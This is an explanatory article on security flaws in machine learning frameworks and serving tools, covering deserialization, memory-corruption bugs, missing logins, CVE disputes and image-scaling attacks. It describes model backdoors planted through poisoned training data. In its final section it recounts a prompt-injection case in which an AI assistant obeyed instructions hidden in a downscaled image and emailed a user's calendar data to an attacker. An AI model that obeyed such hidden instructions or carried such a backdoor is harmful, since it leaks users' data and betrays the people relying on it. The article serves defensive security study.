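# Security vulnerabilities of machine learning frameworks: coding errors, misconfiguration, backdoored libraries and cloud hosting

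## What a machine learning framework does and where it can be attacked

A machine learning framework is a library of code for building, training and running machine learning models. The best known are PyTorch, which began at Facebook's research laboratory, and Google's TensorFlow. A model consists mostly of weights, numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. During training, the framework feeds examples through the model, measures the error, computes how the error would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Once the model is in service, the framework only feeds inputs through it. Developers write models in Python, but the heavy arithmetic runs in compiled code and on graphics processors (GPUs). The PyTorch 2.6.0 source package contains about 1.28 million lines of Python and 900,000 lines of C++.

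Code on that scale contains mistakes. But a framework's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out, extends well beyond its own code. A framework loads files from untrusted sources, controls specialized hardware and often runs on machines owned by someone else.

### One job, layer by layer

A company might download a language model from a public hub, train it further on its own customer records and serve the result from rented GPUs. At each step, some piece of software acts on an input without checking it, which security engineers call trusting another component.

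The job starts with two downloads, the framework and a model file. The framework comes as a package, the published form of a library, usually from the Python Package Index (PyPI). The installer also fetches the package's dependencies, the other packages it needs, so the user has to trust whoever controls each of them. TensorFlow's developers describe models in their security policy as programs that the framework executes, so using a stranger's model amounts to running a stranger's code. PyTorch's developers take the same position. Loading a model file involves deserialization, which means rebuilding objects in memory from a stored file or a network message. PyTorch has traditionally used pickle for this, Python's own storage format, which can run code while a program reads it. PyTorch's developers now prefer safetensors, a format that stores little besides the weights. They consider a restricted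 loading mode safe as far as they know, but say that untrusted files should never be loaded without restrictions. Even a file of plain values can do harm. If a program builds a file path from text in a saved model, whoever edits that text chooses which file the program opens.

The framework next loads the company's own records, decoding images, audio, tables and text into arrays of numbers. Decoders are built for files that follow the rules of their format, so a malicious file that breaks those rules may exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in code or design that lets someone break a system's security. TensorFlow's developers consider only a few formats safe to accept from strangers, including PNG, GIF, WAV and CSV. For all other formats, they recommend a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. Those other formats include JPEG, which is surely one of the most common image formats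 in training sets.

Preprocessing then puts the decoded data into the form the model needs by rescaling numbers, resizing images and splitting text into pieces. This layer relies on its own scripts and libraries being sound. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, point out that an attacker who alters the rescaling step can bias everything the model later produces, and that a compromised library could add noise to images or cut text short. Such changes don't cause a crash, so the model runs on altered data without its owners knowing.

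The framework itself does the training. Its compiled operations depend on arrays having the right sizes, and TensorFlow skips some size checks by default. The developers expect little harm from this, since an attacker would need control of the model to exploit the gap, and anyone with that control can already run code. When training uses several machines, the framework also links them over a network. For speed, PyTorch's links have no authorization or encryption, and they accept connections from anywhere. Anyone who can reach them can run their own programs on the machines, which is called remote code execution.

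A compiler sits between the framework and the chip and turns the model's operations into machine code for a particular processor. TensorFlow's developers consider their compiler's recommended entry points safe, but consider some of its testing and debugging tools unsafe for untrusted data. Compilers also save finished code in a cache folder to avoid repeating work. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, loads its cache folders without checking them for tampering, although some of the formats can run code. On vLLM's *Security* page, its developers ask operators to protect the folder as carefully as the installation itself.

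The driver, which is part of the most privileged layer of the operating system, passes the machine code to the GPU. The GPU depends on firmware, which is software its manufacturer installs in the device. A framework has to rely on both the driver and the firmware. TensorFlow's developers mention research suggesting that one program on a GPU could extract data from another through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing. They refer reports of hardware flaws to the manufacturer. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in which someone with physical access reads the unencrypted traffic to and from a GPU and recovers an entire model.

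A job scheduler decides which machine runs which piece of the work. Ray, a common choice, runs any code that a client submits. According to Ray's *Security* page, it does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit, a kind of concealed malware. Ray's developers assume that the network is safe and the code is trusted, and they rely on operators to isolate jobs by running separate clusters. Ray has offered built-in token-based login only since version 2.52.0.

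An inference server, such as vLLM, loads the finished model and uses it to answer requests. vLLM's operators can require an API key, a password sent with each request, but the key protects only some of the server's addresses. Others need no key, including one that runs the same model and one that can change its weights. The developers therefore recommend putting a second program in front of the server that forwards only approved requests.

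All of this runs under a cloud account, which holds the storage, the rented machines and the credentials that unlock them. Providers often run programs in containers, which separate them from other programs on a machine but share its operating system kernel. Providers may also put several customers, called tenants, on the same equipment. In its instructions for running several Ray clusters on one such system, Google Cloud warns that the separation is enough only for trusted code and for teams that trust each other with their data.

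### Flaws, unsafe settings and two kinds of backdoor

A publicly disclosed vulnerability can receive a public identifier, called a CVE, and a CVSS score from 0 to 10 that rates its severity. CVE-2026-48746, for instance, let callers use vLLM without the key that the operator had set. The *CVE-2026-48746* entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a score of 9.1 and lists every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 as vulnerable. A misconfiguration, by contrast, is an unsafe setup of software that may itself be sound. An operator who puts a vLLM server on the internet with no key gives attackers the same access without any coding error.

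Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on what the framework's developers promised, so CVE counts reflect their policies as well as their code. TensorFlow's developers recognise a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have described as safe, and they hold users responsible for keeping tenants apart. PyTorch's developers likewise exclude problems with their unprotected network links. When someone obtained a CVE for remote code execution through those links, multiple parties disputed it as intended behaviour, according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* entry.

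"Backdoor" also has two meanings. A software backdoor is hidden code that gives an attacker access to a machine or its secrets, such as code in a package that copies passwords and sends them to the attacker. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known case in which an image classifier recognises stop signs correctly unless they bear a small yellow square, in which case it classifies them as speed limit signs. A sandbox can contain a software backdoor but not a model backdoor, which acts through the model's ordinary output, and the sandbox has to let that output through.

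Machine learning frameworks inherit many of their security problems from general computing. Buffer overflows, stolen passwords, compromised packages, processors that leak data and faulty firmware all caused trouble long before deep learning. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) entry, for example, traces the vLLM flaw above to general-purpose web servers and to Starlette, a web library that relied on them too readily. Neither the servers nor Starlette is specific to machine learning.

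### Why the attack surface may be larger

Four reasons are often given for thinking that machine learning adds to these inherited weaknesses. One is that people treat a downloaded model like a photograph or a spreadsheet, though it may carry code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that handles vulnerability reports, described an example in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). Keras, a programming layer on top of TensorFlow, let model makers embed Python functions in a saved model, and older versions ran them without checks. Google did not consider this a vulnerability because it thought its documentation covered the matter sufficiently. CERT/CC published a CVE anyway, arguing that many newcomers assume a model will only compute predictions and that developers should make the software match that assumption. CERT/CC has the stronger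 argument, since a warning in the documentation protects only the people who read it.

Learned behaviour also has no written specification to test against. A programmer can state what a sorting routine must return, but nobody can write down the correct output of a language model for every input. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that verifying a model on every possible input can be almost impossible because there may be billions. Testers instead measure accuracy on a sample, so the tampered classifier will pass if no stop sign in the sample has a yellow square on it.

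The third reason is what an intruder can reach. A training job must read the company's data, write the model's weights and use expensive hardware, and it often holds the credentials for all three. According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), if an inference server has no login, outsiders can use up GPU time and copy or corrupt models. A single configuration file exposed by accident can reveal the keys to an organisation's paid AI services. PyTorch's maintainers require approval before code from outside contributors runs on their test machines, because GPUs make those machines "a lucrative target for resource misuse".

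Many of these tools come from laboratories and clusters where everyone on the network was a colleague, and their makers assume that the operator will provide a trusted network. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) argue in *InferD* that the tools' exposure on the internet is a predictable result of this design, not just of carelessness. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer by default, but its documented setting for several users opens it to the whole network. Hammouchi and Lenzini cite a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language model services in which logins and encryption were widely absent. In Ray's case, Saglam (2025) conceded in Anyscale's announcement *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that the lack of a login had been sufficient for trusted environments but "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments".

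Only one of these reasons, the missing specification, concerns learning itself. The others concern how people package models and where they run them. In *Learned Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried to isolate the security risks that come from learning itself. They studied a related subject, "learned systems", which are databases and similar systems that use a model internally to run faster. They left out every attack that machine learning did not make easier and traced the rest to two root causes. Training on past activity creates new flows of information inside the system, and a model tuned for the average case performs badly on rare inputs that an attacker deliberately chooses.

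Experiments confirmed both causes. BAO, a component that uses past database queries to learn how to run later ones quickly, let an attacker infer from a query's running time whether someone had executed it before. ALEX, a learned index for looking up records, has no worst-case guarantee, and a crafted series of entries made its memory use grow exponentially. The index crashed within seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory and in about ten minutes on one with 512 GB. Better guarantees may fix the second problem, but the first is harder to fix because a shared system that adapts to all its users will reveal something about each of them. Schuster and colleagues add that processor caches, which also adapt to past use, have suffered timing attacks for the same reason, so this root cause is older than modern machine learning.

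### The view that the flaws are ordinary

That observation suggests that most of these weaknesses are ordinary bugs that call for ordinary care. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring, writing on behalf of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, say that "AI is a type of software system." They accept that some problems are specific to AI, such as inputs crafted to make a model misclassify. But an attacker who wants wrong outputs can also get them by breaking into the underlying machine with existing methods. Protecting the model therefore matters mainly once the rest of the system is secure.

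Surveys of reported flaws give this view considerable support. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that mention language model components and found no new class of coding weakness. The most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and unsafe deserialization. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) classified the problems that developers raised in 753 online discussions. About 84% of these were in software, deployment, dependencies or outside services, and the rest were in models or data. Their definition of a security issue includes crashes from incompatible software, but the share is still about 80% without those crashes.

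Neither survey settles the matter, because advisories describe defects in code and may never include a tampered model that has no defective code around it. Shifat and colleagues acknowledge that the standard categories similarly omit the model's role in an attack and record only the coding error. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that most flaws in language model software are conventional, but that those involving the model itself more often receive the top severity rating. Nguyen and colleagues also found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, so ordinary care may not be enough.

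The two views differ on what repairs can achieve. If the flaws are ordinary software flaws, a patch, a login or a stricter file format should fix each one and stop the harm. If machine learning adds vulnerabilities of its own, some will remain after a competent operator has made these repairs, because nobody can certify how the model behaves or because a shared system leaks information as it adapts to its users.

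## 2016 onward: coding errors in the frameworks

If machine learning software has mostly ordinary flaws, coding errors should be the clearest example, because a patch can remove them for good. Early research on attacking machine learning focused on the algorithms, such as by slightly altering images so that a correctly written classifier mislabels them. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for mistakes in the code instead, and some of their findings led to fixes as early as 2016.

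### The first searches

Stevens and colleagues mainly tested OpenCV, a library for image processing and face detection, and Malheur, a program that sorts malware samples into families. They used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of mutated inputs and records which ones crash it. A fuzzer does not detect wrong answers, so they modified the program under test. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV found a face, suppressed the crashes that damaged files caused, and inserted a crash at the point where OpenCV finds no face, so that the fuzzer would record missed faces. After 10.1 million variations, it produced a photograph that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV rendered incorrectly, and OpenCV missed the face. The attack needed no knowledge of the model because the picture was damaged before it reached the model.

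They found seven bugs: three in OpenCV, two in Malheur, one in the machine learning library scikit-learn and one in libarchive, which Malheur uses to unpack files. Some images crashed OpenCV. A memory error in Malheur let one crafted file overwrite the measurements of other people's malware samples, so an attacker could change how the program grouped them. The libarchive flaw let a crafted archive run code of the attacker's choice. The Malheur demonstration depended on switching off address randomisation, a standard protection that puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get around it.

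In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) examined the deep learning frameworks TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch (the predecessor of PyTorch). They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVEs. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks depended on, including 11 in OpenCV. Caffe alone relied on more than 130 libraries. Stevens and colleagues had already asked whether Malheur's maintainers should be responsible for bugs in libarchive, but left the question open.

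Xiao and colleagues described three effects of malformed inputs. A crafted sound file could hang a TensorFlow sample program, because an empty array sent a function in NumPy, Python's standard array library, into an endless loop. A flaw in OpenCV's BMP image reader allowed writes outside the image's own memory, which could potentially overwrite a classification result. Through another flaw in the same reader, the researchers used a crafted image to take remote control of a machine running one of Caffe's sample classifiers. OpenCV had reserved room for 256 colours but took the actual number of colours from the file, so a false number made it write past the end of that space.

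They also claimed that OpenCV's developers had not confirmed any of the flaws that Stevens and colleagues found. Stevens and colleagues, however, report that the maintainers had acknowledged three by January 2016. Both teams broke learning systems through the code that reads files, which runs before any learning takes place.

### Why a Python program can corrupt memory

Python protects programmers from most memory errors. If a program tries to access the tenth item of a five-item list, Python raises an error. C++ by default calculates where a tenth item would be and reads or writes there, whatever that memory holds. In a machine learning framework, the user calls a Python function, which passes an array to a fast C++ or GPU routine along with a description of the array's shape and data type. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the fast routine may rely on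 an earlier layer to have checked this description. In PyTorch's EmbeddingBag, a function that looks up and combines rows of a table, the Python code required a one-dimensional list of positions in certain cases, but the C++ code did not enforce this. The fix added the missing check to the C++ code.

Checking a size does not help if the program computes the size wrongly. Suppose a file describes an array of 65,536 by 65,536 elements. The product is 4,294,967,296, one more than the largest number an unsigned 32-bit integer can hold, so the count wraps round to zero and the program reserves memory for zero elements. It then fills the array row by row using the width and height, which each still look reasonable, and writes far beyond the memory it reserved.

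The effect depends on which memory the program writes to, so one bug can have any of the three outcomes that Xiao and colleagues described. If the program isn't allowed to access that memory, the operating system stops it, causing a crash. If the memory holds the model's scores, the prediction changes. If it holds the address of the next piece of code to run, an attacker who controls the written values may be able to take over the machine.

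Many programs use signed 32-bit integers, which also represent negative numbers and hold at most 2,147,483,647. An array with 46,341 rows and columns has more elements than that but takes up only about 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes per element, so a user with a large model could trigger the error by accident. The usual repair is to compute the size in 64 bits and reject anything above a set limit before reserving memory. OpenCV's developers did this for images, with limits on the width, height and total number of pixels.

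### Studies of known flaws

In *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They searched the change histories of seven libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy, up to September 2021 for security-related words. They checked the 5,609 matching changes by hand and kept the 683 that repaired a vulnerability. Errors in managing memory, such as failing to release it, made up 33%, numerical errors 29%, and reads or writes beyond a reserved area of memory 14%. Of TensorFlow's 70 numerical errors, 63 were integer overflows like the one above. In both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the most frequent cause was a failure to check the shape or other properties of an array. Across all seven libraries, the most common repair was to add a check.

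The study lists only 36 CVEs, all for TensorFlow, so for most of the 683 the researchers themselves judged that a change concerned security. Their total includes memory leaks and rounding problems that an attacker might never be able to exploit. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) later examined 3,049 vulnerabilities from TensorFlow, Caffe, OpenCV, Keras and PyTorch, and concluded that flaws in deep learning systems are harder to detect and fix.

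*Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, by Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, tested five static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, on old versions of TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Mlpack that contained 410 known vulnerabilities. A detection counted only if a tool's warning matched the flaw that developers later repaired. Together the tools found five of the vulnerabilities, or 1.2%. An earlier test on conventional programs had found a detection rate between 20% and 53%.

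Two of the tools search for C and C++ functions known to be risky, but framework flaws rarely come from those. In one TensorFlow flaw, the code never checks that an array has at least three dimensions, although a comment records that assumption. To catch this, a tool would have to follow the array from the user's call into the C++ code and recognise TensorFlow's own checking commands along the way. The tools missed nearly all of the 410 cases, though the 1.2% figure may somewhat understate their performance, because the cases include defects with no security effect and the researchers set several tools to report only security problems.

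### Testing frameworks against each other

Frameworks are difficult to fuzz. Fuzzers favour inputs that send a program down new paths, but Xiao and colleagues noticed that nearly every image takes the same path through a classifier. A fuzzer also needs some way to recognise a wrong answer when nothing crashes. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) addresses this second problem with TensorScope, a tool that gives the same input to matching functions in two frameworks and compares the results.

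TensorScope identifies matching functions in different frameworks by using model converters, which are programs that translate a model from one framework to another. It also collects each function's rules for acceptable inputs from the documentation and code. Where two frameworks have different rules for the same operation, it tests inputs near the disagreement, since one framework may be missing a check. When a framework rejects an input, the tool uses the error message to correct the next input.

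TensorScope found 257 bugs, 230 of them new, in 72 hours of testing on 1,658 functions from six frameworks. The bugs caused crashes in 177 cases and inconsistent results in 80, and 158 of them came from missing checks. Eight flaws received CVEs, five of them in TensorFlow with a score of 7.5. Deng and colleagues concede that an attacker would usually have to supply a crafted model to reach such functions, so the five add little danger by the standard of TensorFlow's security policy.

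The silent bugs may matter more. One converter wrongly changed 8-bit integers into 32-bit floating-point numbers. Conversion reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, a small image classifier, from 72.3% to 68.8% on 50,000 test images. The converted model misclassified a snail as a bubble, though the original had classified it correctly. An attacker who knew of the bug could choose images that pass every test on the original model and fail only after a company converts it. None of the eight CVEs covers this kind of bug.

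### AI joins the search

By 2026, researchers were using language models to examine the code. Yang and colleagues built Phoenix, which starts from 40 past PyTorch repairs and 16 general descriptions of security weaknesses. For each repair or description, a model finds related code and records how an array's properties pass between the Python, C++ and GPU layers. It then checks whether each layer maintains the conditions the others rely on.

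Phoenix raised 36 alarms on PyTorch, and 31 were real bugs. The maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted 20 repairs. Clang's static analyser, one of the five tools in the earlier test, raised 218 alarms on the same code, all of them false. One of the bugs Phoenix found was a missing pair of brackets in the code that calculated how many communication channels fitted in a shared GPU buffer. The code should have divided the buffer's size by the product of two numbers, but it divided by the first and multiplied by the second. The resulting limit was too high, so the check could let through channels that did not exist. Two AI-assisted fuzzers together found 20 bugs, only one of which was among Phoenix's 31. Each method evidently finds errors that the other misses, and many probably remain.

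Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, widened the search to the training tools, model servers and agent software around the frameworks. They looked for patterns that recur across projects in 251 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, dating from January 2024 onward, in 18 projects. Requests that exhaust a model server's resources accounted for 16 vulnerabilities in four projects, and access-control bypasses accounted for 13 in four projects. Servers that fetch any web address a caller supplies accounted for 11 in seven projects, and unsafe loading of model files accounted for nine in five projects. None of these four patterns is a memory error, probably because so much of this software is in Python.

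Dong and colleagues attribute the repeated errors to teams rebuilding the same functions independently. LLaMA-Factory, a tool for further training of language models, passed a user-supplied file path straight to an unsafe loader. ms-swift, a similar tool, reached the same kind of loader by assembling and running a separate command. A search for copied code, or for a direct call from one function to the other, would miss the connection.

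Their tool, InfraScope, therefore starts from a disclosed flaw and describes how an attacker's input reaches the dangerous operation. One AI agent maps the functions of another project, a second inspects the parts that do similar work to the flawed code, and a third tries to confirm each suspected flaw in an isolated container. The researchers gave InfraScope eight known flaws and 20 projects. They compared it with Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the warnings of a conventional analyser. The number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, gives a rough measure of cost.

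| Tool | Real flaws found | False alarms | Real flaws missed | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 |

InfraScope's advantage is accuracy, since about three in four of its reports were correct. It still missed 45 of the 69 real flaws that at least one of the tools found, and all the tools may have missed others. It missed them mainly because it looks only for close relatives of the known flaw, while the other tools looked for any flaw of the same type. A limit of three rounds of inspection per project also contributed. In one project that accounted for many of the misses, the relevant flaws turned up after the eighth round, at roughly three times the cost. InfraScope found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including those from a separate test on the agent program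 OpenClaw. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them when the paper appeared, and four had CVEs.

### More reports than maintainers can read

Vulnerability disclosures across all software rose steeply in 2026. In June, the incident-response association FIRST expected about 66,000 CVEs for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). FIRST attributed the rise mostly to AI tools and partly to databases catching up on old records. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the actual count passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025.

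Published figures for the frameworks do not show the same rise. The tracking site stack.watch lists three CVEs for PyTorch in 2024, 16 in 2025 and four so far in 2026. The Linux distribution Debian lists at least five with 2026 numbers, including one in TorchServe, a separate program for serving PyTorch models. One of the year's flaws is a serious memory corruption error in PyTorch's restricted mode for loading model files, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) scores at 8.8. These counts are a poor measure of how many bugs people are finding, because developers can accept fixes like those from Phoenix as routine corrections without any CVE.

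The maintainers of PyTorch and TensorFlow do not appear to have published how many security reports they receive, so the best evidence comes from other open-source projects. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL said its security mail had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios, in *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and some now get hundreds at once. Each report can take a maintainer two to eight hours.

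Many of the earlier AI reports were worthless, but Robinson says stronger models began to produce large numbers of genuine findings in spring 2026. Repairs have not kept up. Anthropic used its Mythos model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By June it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 of them, and developers had patched 97, or about 6%, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

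### Which flaws deserve a CVE

As vulnerability reports increase, so do disputes about what counts as a vulnerability. Several of InfraScope's false alarms concerned features that worked as intended, such as a notebook that runs whatever code its authorised user types. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) gives the similar example of a program that already needs full control of the machine to run, whose ability to take privileged actions is therefore not a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, made the same complaint in October, saying in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that AI is "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding their security context.

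A CVE does not settle such arguments, because a flaw can receive one before the software's developers respond. Debian's *CVE-2026-4538* entry describes a deserialization flaw in PyTorch that an attacker can exploit only with local access to the machine. The CVE appeared before the project had responded to a proposed code change that pointed out the problem. A CVE can also describe a flaw that does not exist. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs that came from a single online repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them, even though they had reached the US government's official database, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*.

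The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that models should not receive CVEs. Its reasoning is that CVEs exist to track separate, fixable weaknesses, while a model is a file of numbers that other software loads and exposes. NVIDIA compares the model to a database. If a web application lets strangers send their own commands to its database, the flaw is in the application, because the database worked as designed. Likewise, NVIDIA argues, a model that misreads a manipulated image or reveals some of its training data is performing its normal calculation, and the application should have limited who could query it and how.

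For any suspected flaw in a model, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help its users fix it. For model theft, training data leaks and manipulated inputs, NVIDIA answers no in almost every case, because any model open to unlimited queries is susceptible. If a model file runs harmful code when loaded, NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the file format or the framework. It allows one possible exception, for weights deliberately poisoned to create a backdoor, though it thinks checking where a model came from would often work better.

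The best reply starts from that exception. A backdoored weights file passes both of NVIDIA's tests, because its faulty behavior is specific to that file and users can replace the file. Checks on origin can help someone decide whether to download it. But if a researcher later finds a backdoor, a company already running the file would not learn of it from those checks. It could learn of it from a public identifier.

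NVIDIA's rule also assumes that flaws not recorded against models will be recorded against frameworks, but this often hasn't happened when the harm is a wrong answer. The bugs that gave Stevens and colleagues wrong predictions or groupings received no CVEs, although one was a memory error, and developers marked many of them as problems they would not fix. The converter bug that reduced MobileNet's accuracy by 3.5 points was clearly a flaw in code, but it is not among the CVEs that Deng and colleagues list either. NVIDIA is right that a separate CVE for every model that can be fooled would help nobody. But its rule works only if framework developers treat a corrupted prediction as a security failure, as they already treat a crash.

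## 2019 onward: tampering with what enters and leaves the model

A prediction can also go wrong when the framework and the model both work as their developers intended. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, created images that turn into entirely different pictures when a program shrinks them, as most image classifiers do before the model runs. The model then correctly classifies a picture that people viewing the original do not see. Ordinary code around the model does this resizing, and also decodes the upload, interprets the model's output and sends the result to the user. A weakness in any of this code can let an attacker change the input or misuse the output without altering the model's weights.

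### Decoding the upload

Images and videos reach the server as compressed files, which a decoder has to unpack. In 2017, researchers took over a machine through OpenCV's BMP image reader, and nine years later vLLM was vulnerable to a similar attack. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) entry, which summarises the vLLM project's advisory, the server unpacked video with a JPEG2000 decoder from OpenCV and the media library FFmpeg, and a malicious file could make this decoder write past the end of its memory.

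Address randomisation makes an overflow like this hard to exploit, and Stevens and colleagues had to switch it off for their demonstration on Malheur. In vLLM, another flaw let attackers get around this protection. When a caller sent an invalid image, Pillow, Python's usual image library, raised an error, and vLLM returned the error text with a memory address in it. According to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), that address cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight.

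Together, the two flaws allowed remote code execution and received a CVSS score of 9.8. A vLLM server requires no login by default, and setting an API key did not prevent the attack, which also worked through an endpoint that the key does not protect. Only servers running a video model were at risk. The developers fixed the problem in version 0.14.1. Keeping memory addresses out of error messages is a trivial change that would have made the overflow far harder to exploit.

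A small compressed file can unpack into one large enough to exhaust memory, even when the decoder has no bugs. Pillow therefore limits the number of pixels in an image. vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of NVIDIA models that read images as well as text, changed this limit at startup. Because Pillow keeps the limit as one setting for the whole program, the change applied throughout the server, and callers without a login could exhaust its memory with crafted images. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, affected versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.25.0. Ferris (2026) argues in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that the flaw's severity score of 7.5 understates the harm, because GPU servers are expensive to restart and often cannot resume interrupted work.

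vLLM's limits on other media failed for equally mundane reasons. The server accepted audio files of up to 25 MB, but it measured the compressed file. Corgea's *vLLM* advisory describes a 25 MB recording that grew to about 14.9 GB when decoded, roughly 600 times its original size. Two later versions read the entire upload into memory before checking its size at all, as INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) entry explains, so the rejection came too late to save any memory. For video, the server enforced a default limit of 32 frames on one route and ignored it on another, according to the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution. Very small inputs could do damage too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) entry describes an image of a single pixel that stopped any server running an Idefics3 model, because its dimensions did not match what the code expected and nothing handled the resulting error.

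Ferris blames the usual assumption of a trusted network rather than poor engineering in vLLM, but that assumption explains a missing login better than it explains these bugs. The developers had clearly expected oversized uploads, since they wrote limits for them, but the limits measured the wrong quantity, ran too late or covered only one route. A patch fully fixes such an error, but new models keep arriving with their own processing code, and the Nemotron-VL and Idefics3 flaws were each in code specific to one model family.

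### Resizing the image

Many classifiers accept images of only one size, so a program has to shrink most photographs first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel of the original for each pixel of the smaller image and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of attacks that exploit this, uses the example of a 4-by-4 image reduced to 2 by 2. Only four of the 16 pixels affect the smaller image, so an attacker can fill the other 12 with anything.

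The share of pixels read falls quickly with larger reductions. Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100 reads 10,000 of the original million pixels, or 1%. The model receives only those pixels. An attacker could store a stop sign in them and leave a landscape in the other 99%. A person looking at the full image would see the landscape with a faint scatter of dots, one in each block of 10 by 10 pixels.

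More elaborate methods read more of the image. Bilinear scaling blends four original pixels into each new one and bicubic scaling blends 16, so in the same example they would read at most 4% and 16% of the image, unless the program widens the area it samples as the reduction grows. They also give some of those pixels much more weight than others. Quiring and Rieck, in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020), describe the attacker's task as finding a small change Δ to a source image S. The result, A = S + Δ, must still look like S at full size but match a different image T after scaling. Xiao, Chen and colleagues automated this search for the common scaling methods and tested the resulting images on image classifiers and web browsers.

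*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that even a model that no subtle alteration could fool would give the answer the attacker wants, because the scaled image is a perfect example of whatever the attacker chose. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that some common vision systems were vulnerable in their default settings, and that a human reviewer could approve a harmless picture while the machine received a malicious one. The attack can also get forbidden content past an automated filter while people still see it. Quiring and Rieck applied the method to training data. Someone planting a backdoor in a model has to put the trigger into training images, where a person inspecting the files might notice it. With a scaling attack, the trigger appears only after the training program shrinks the images.

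Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced all of this to scaling methods that do not treat every pixel equally. Area scaling, which several image libraries offer, fixes this by averaging each block, so in the example above every original pixel contributes a hundredth of the new one. To turn a white pixel black in the small image, an attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which a person would see. Quiring, Klein and colleagues also developed their own defence, which held up against attackers who adapted to it.

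The weakness was still present in commercial systems five years later, and by then the hidden picture could contain instructions. Language models that read images may obey text in them, which exposes the models to prompt injection, where an attacker slips instructions into a model's input. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The researchers connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links applications, using a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user. When the user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, the assistant followed instructions that appeared in the shrunken copy and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker.

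Trail of Bits used the same method to hide instructions from users of Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Gemini website and Vertex AI Studio, Google's development tool. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, so its users could not see the scaled image that the model received. To tailor the images to each system, the researchers first had to identify its scaling method by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

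Trail of Bits advises against relying on a supposedly safer scaling method. It recommends limiting the size of uploads so that no scaling is necessary, or at least showing users the image the model will receive. Above all, text inside an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. This advice is consistent with the research on area scaling. That method stops an attacker from hiding a picture in a few selected pixels, but it does not guarantee that an image has the same meaning at every size.

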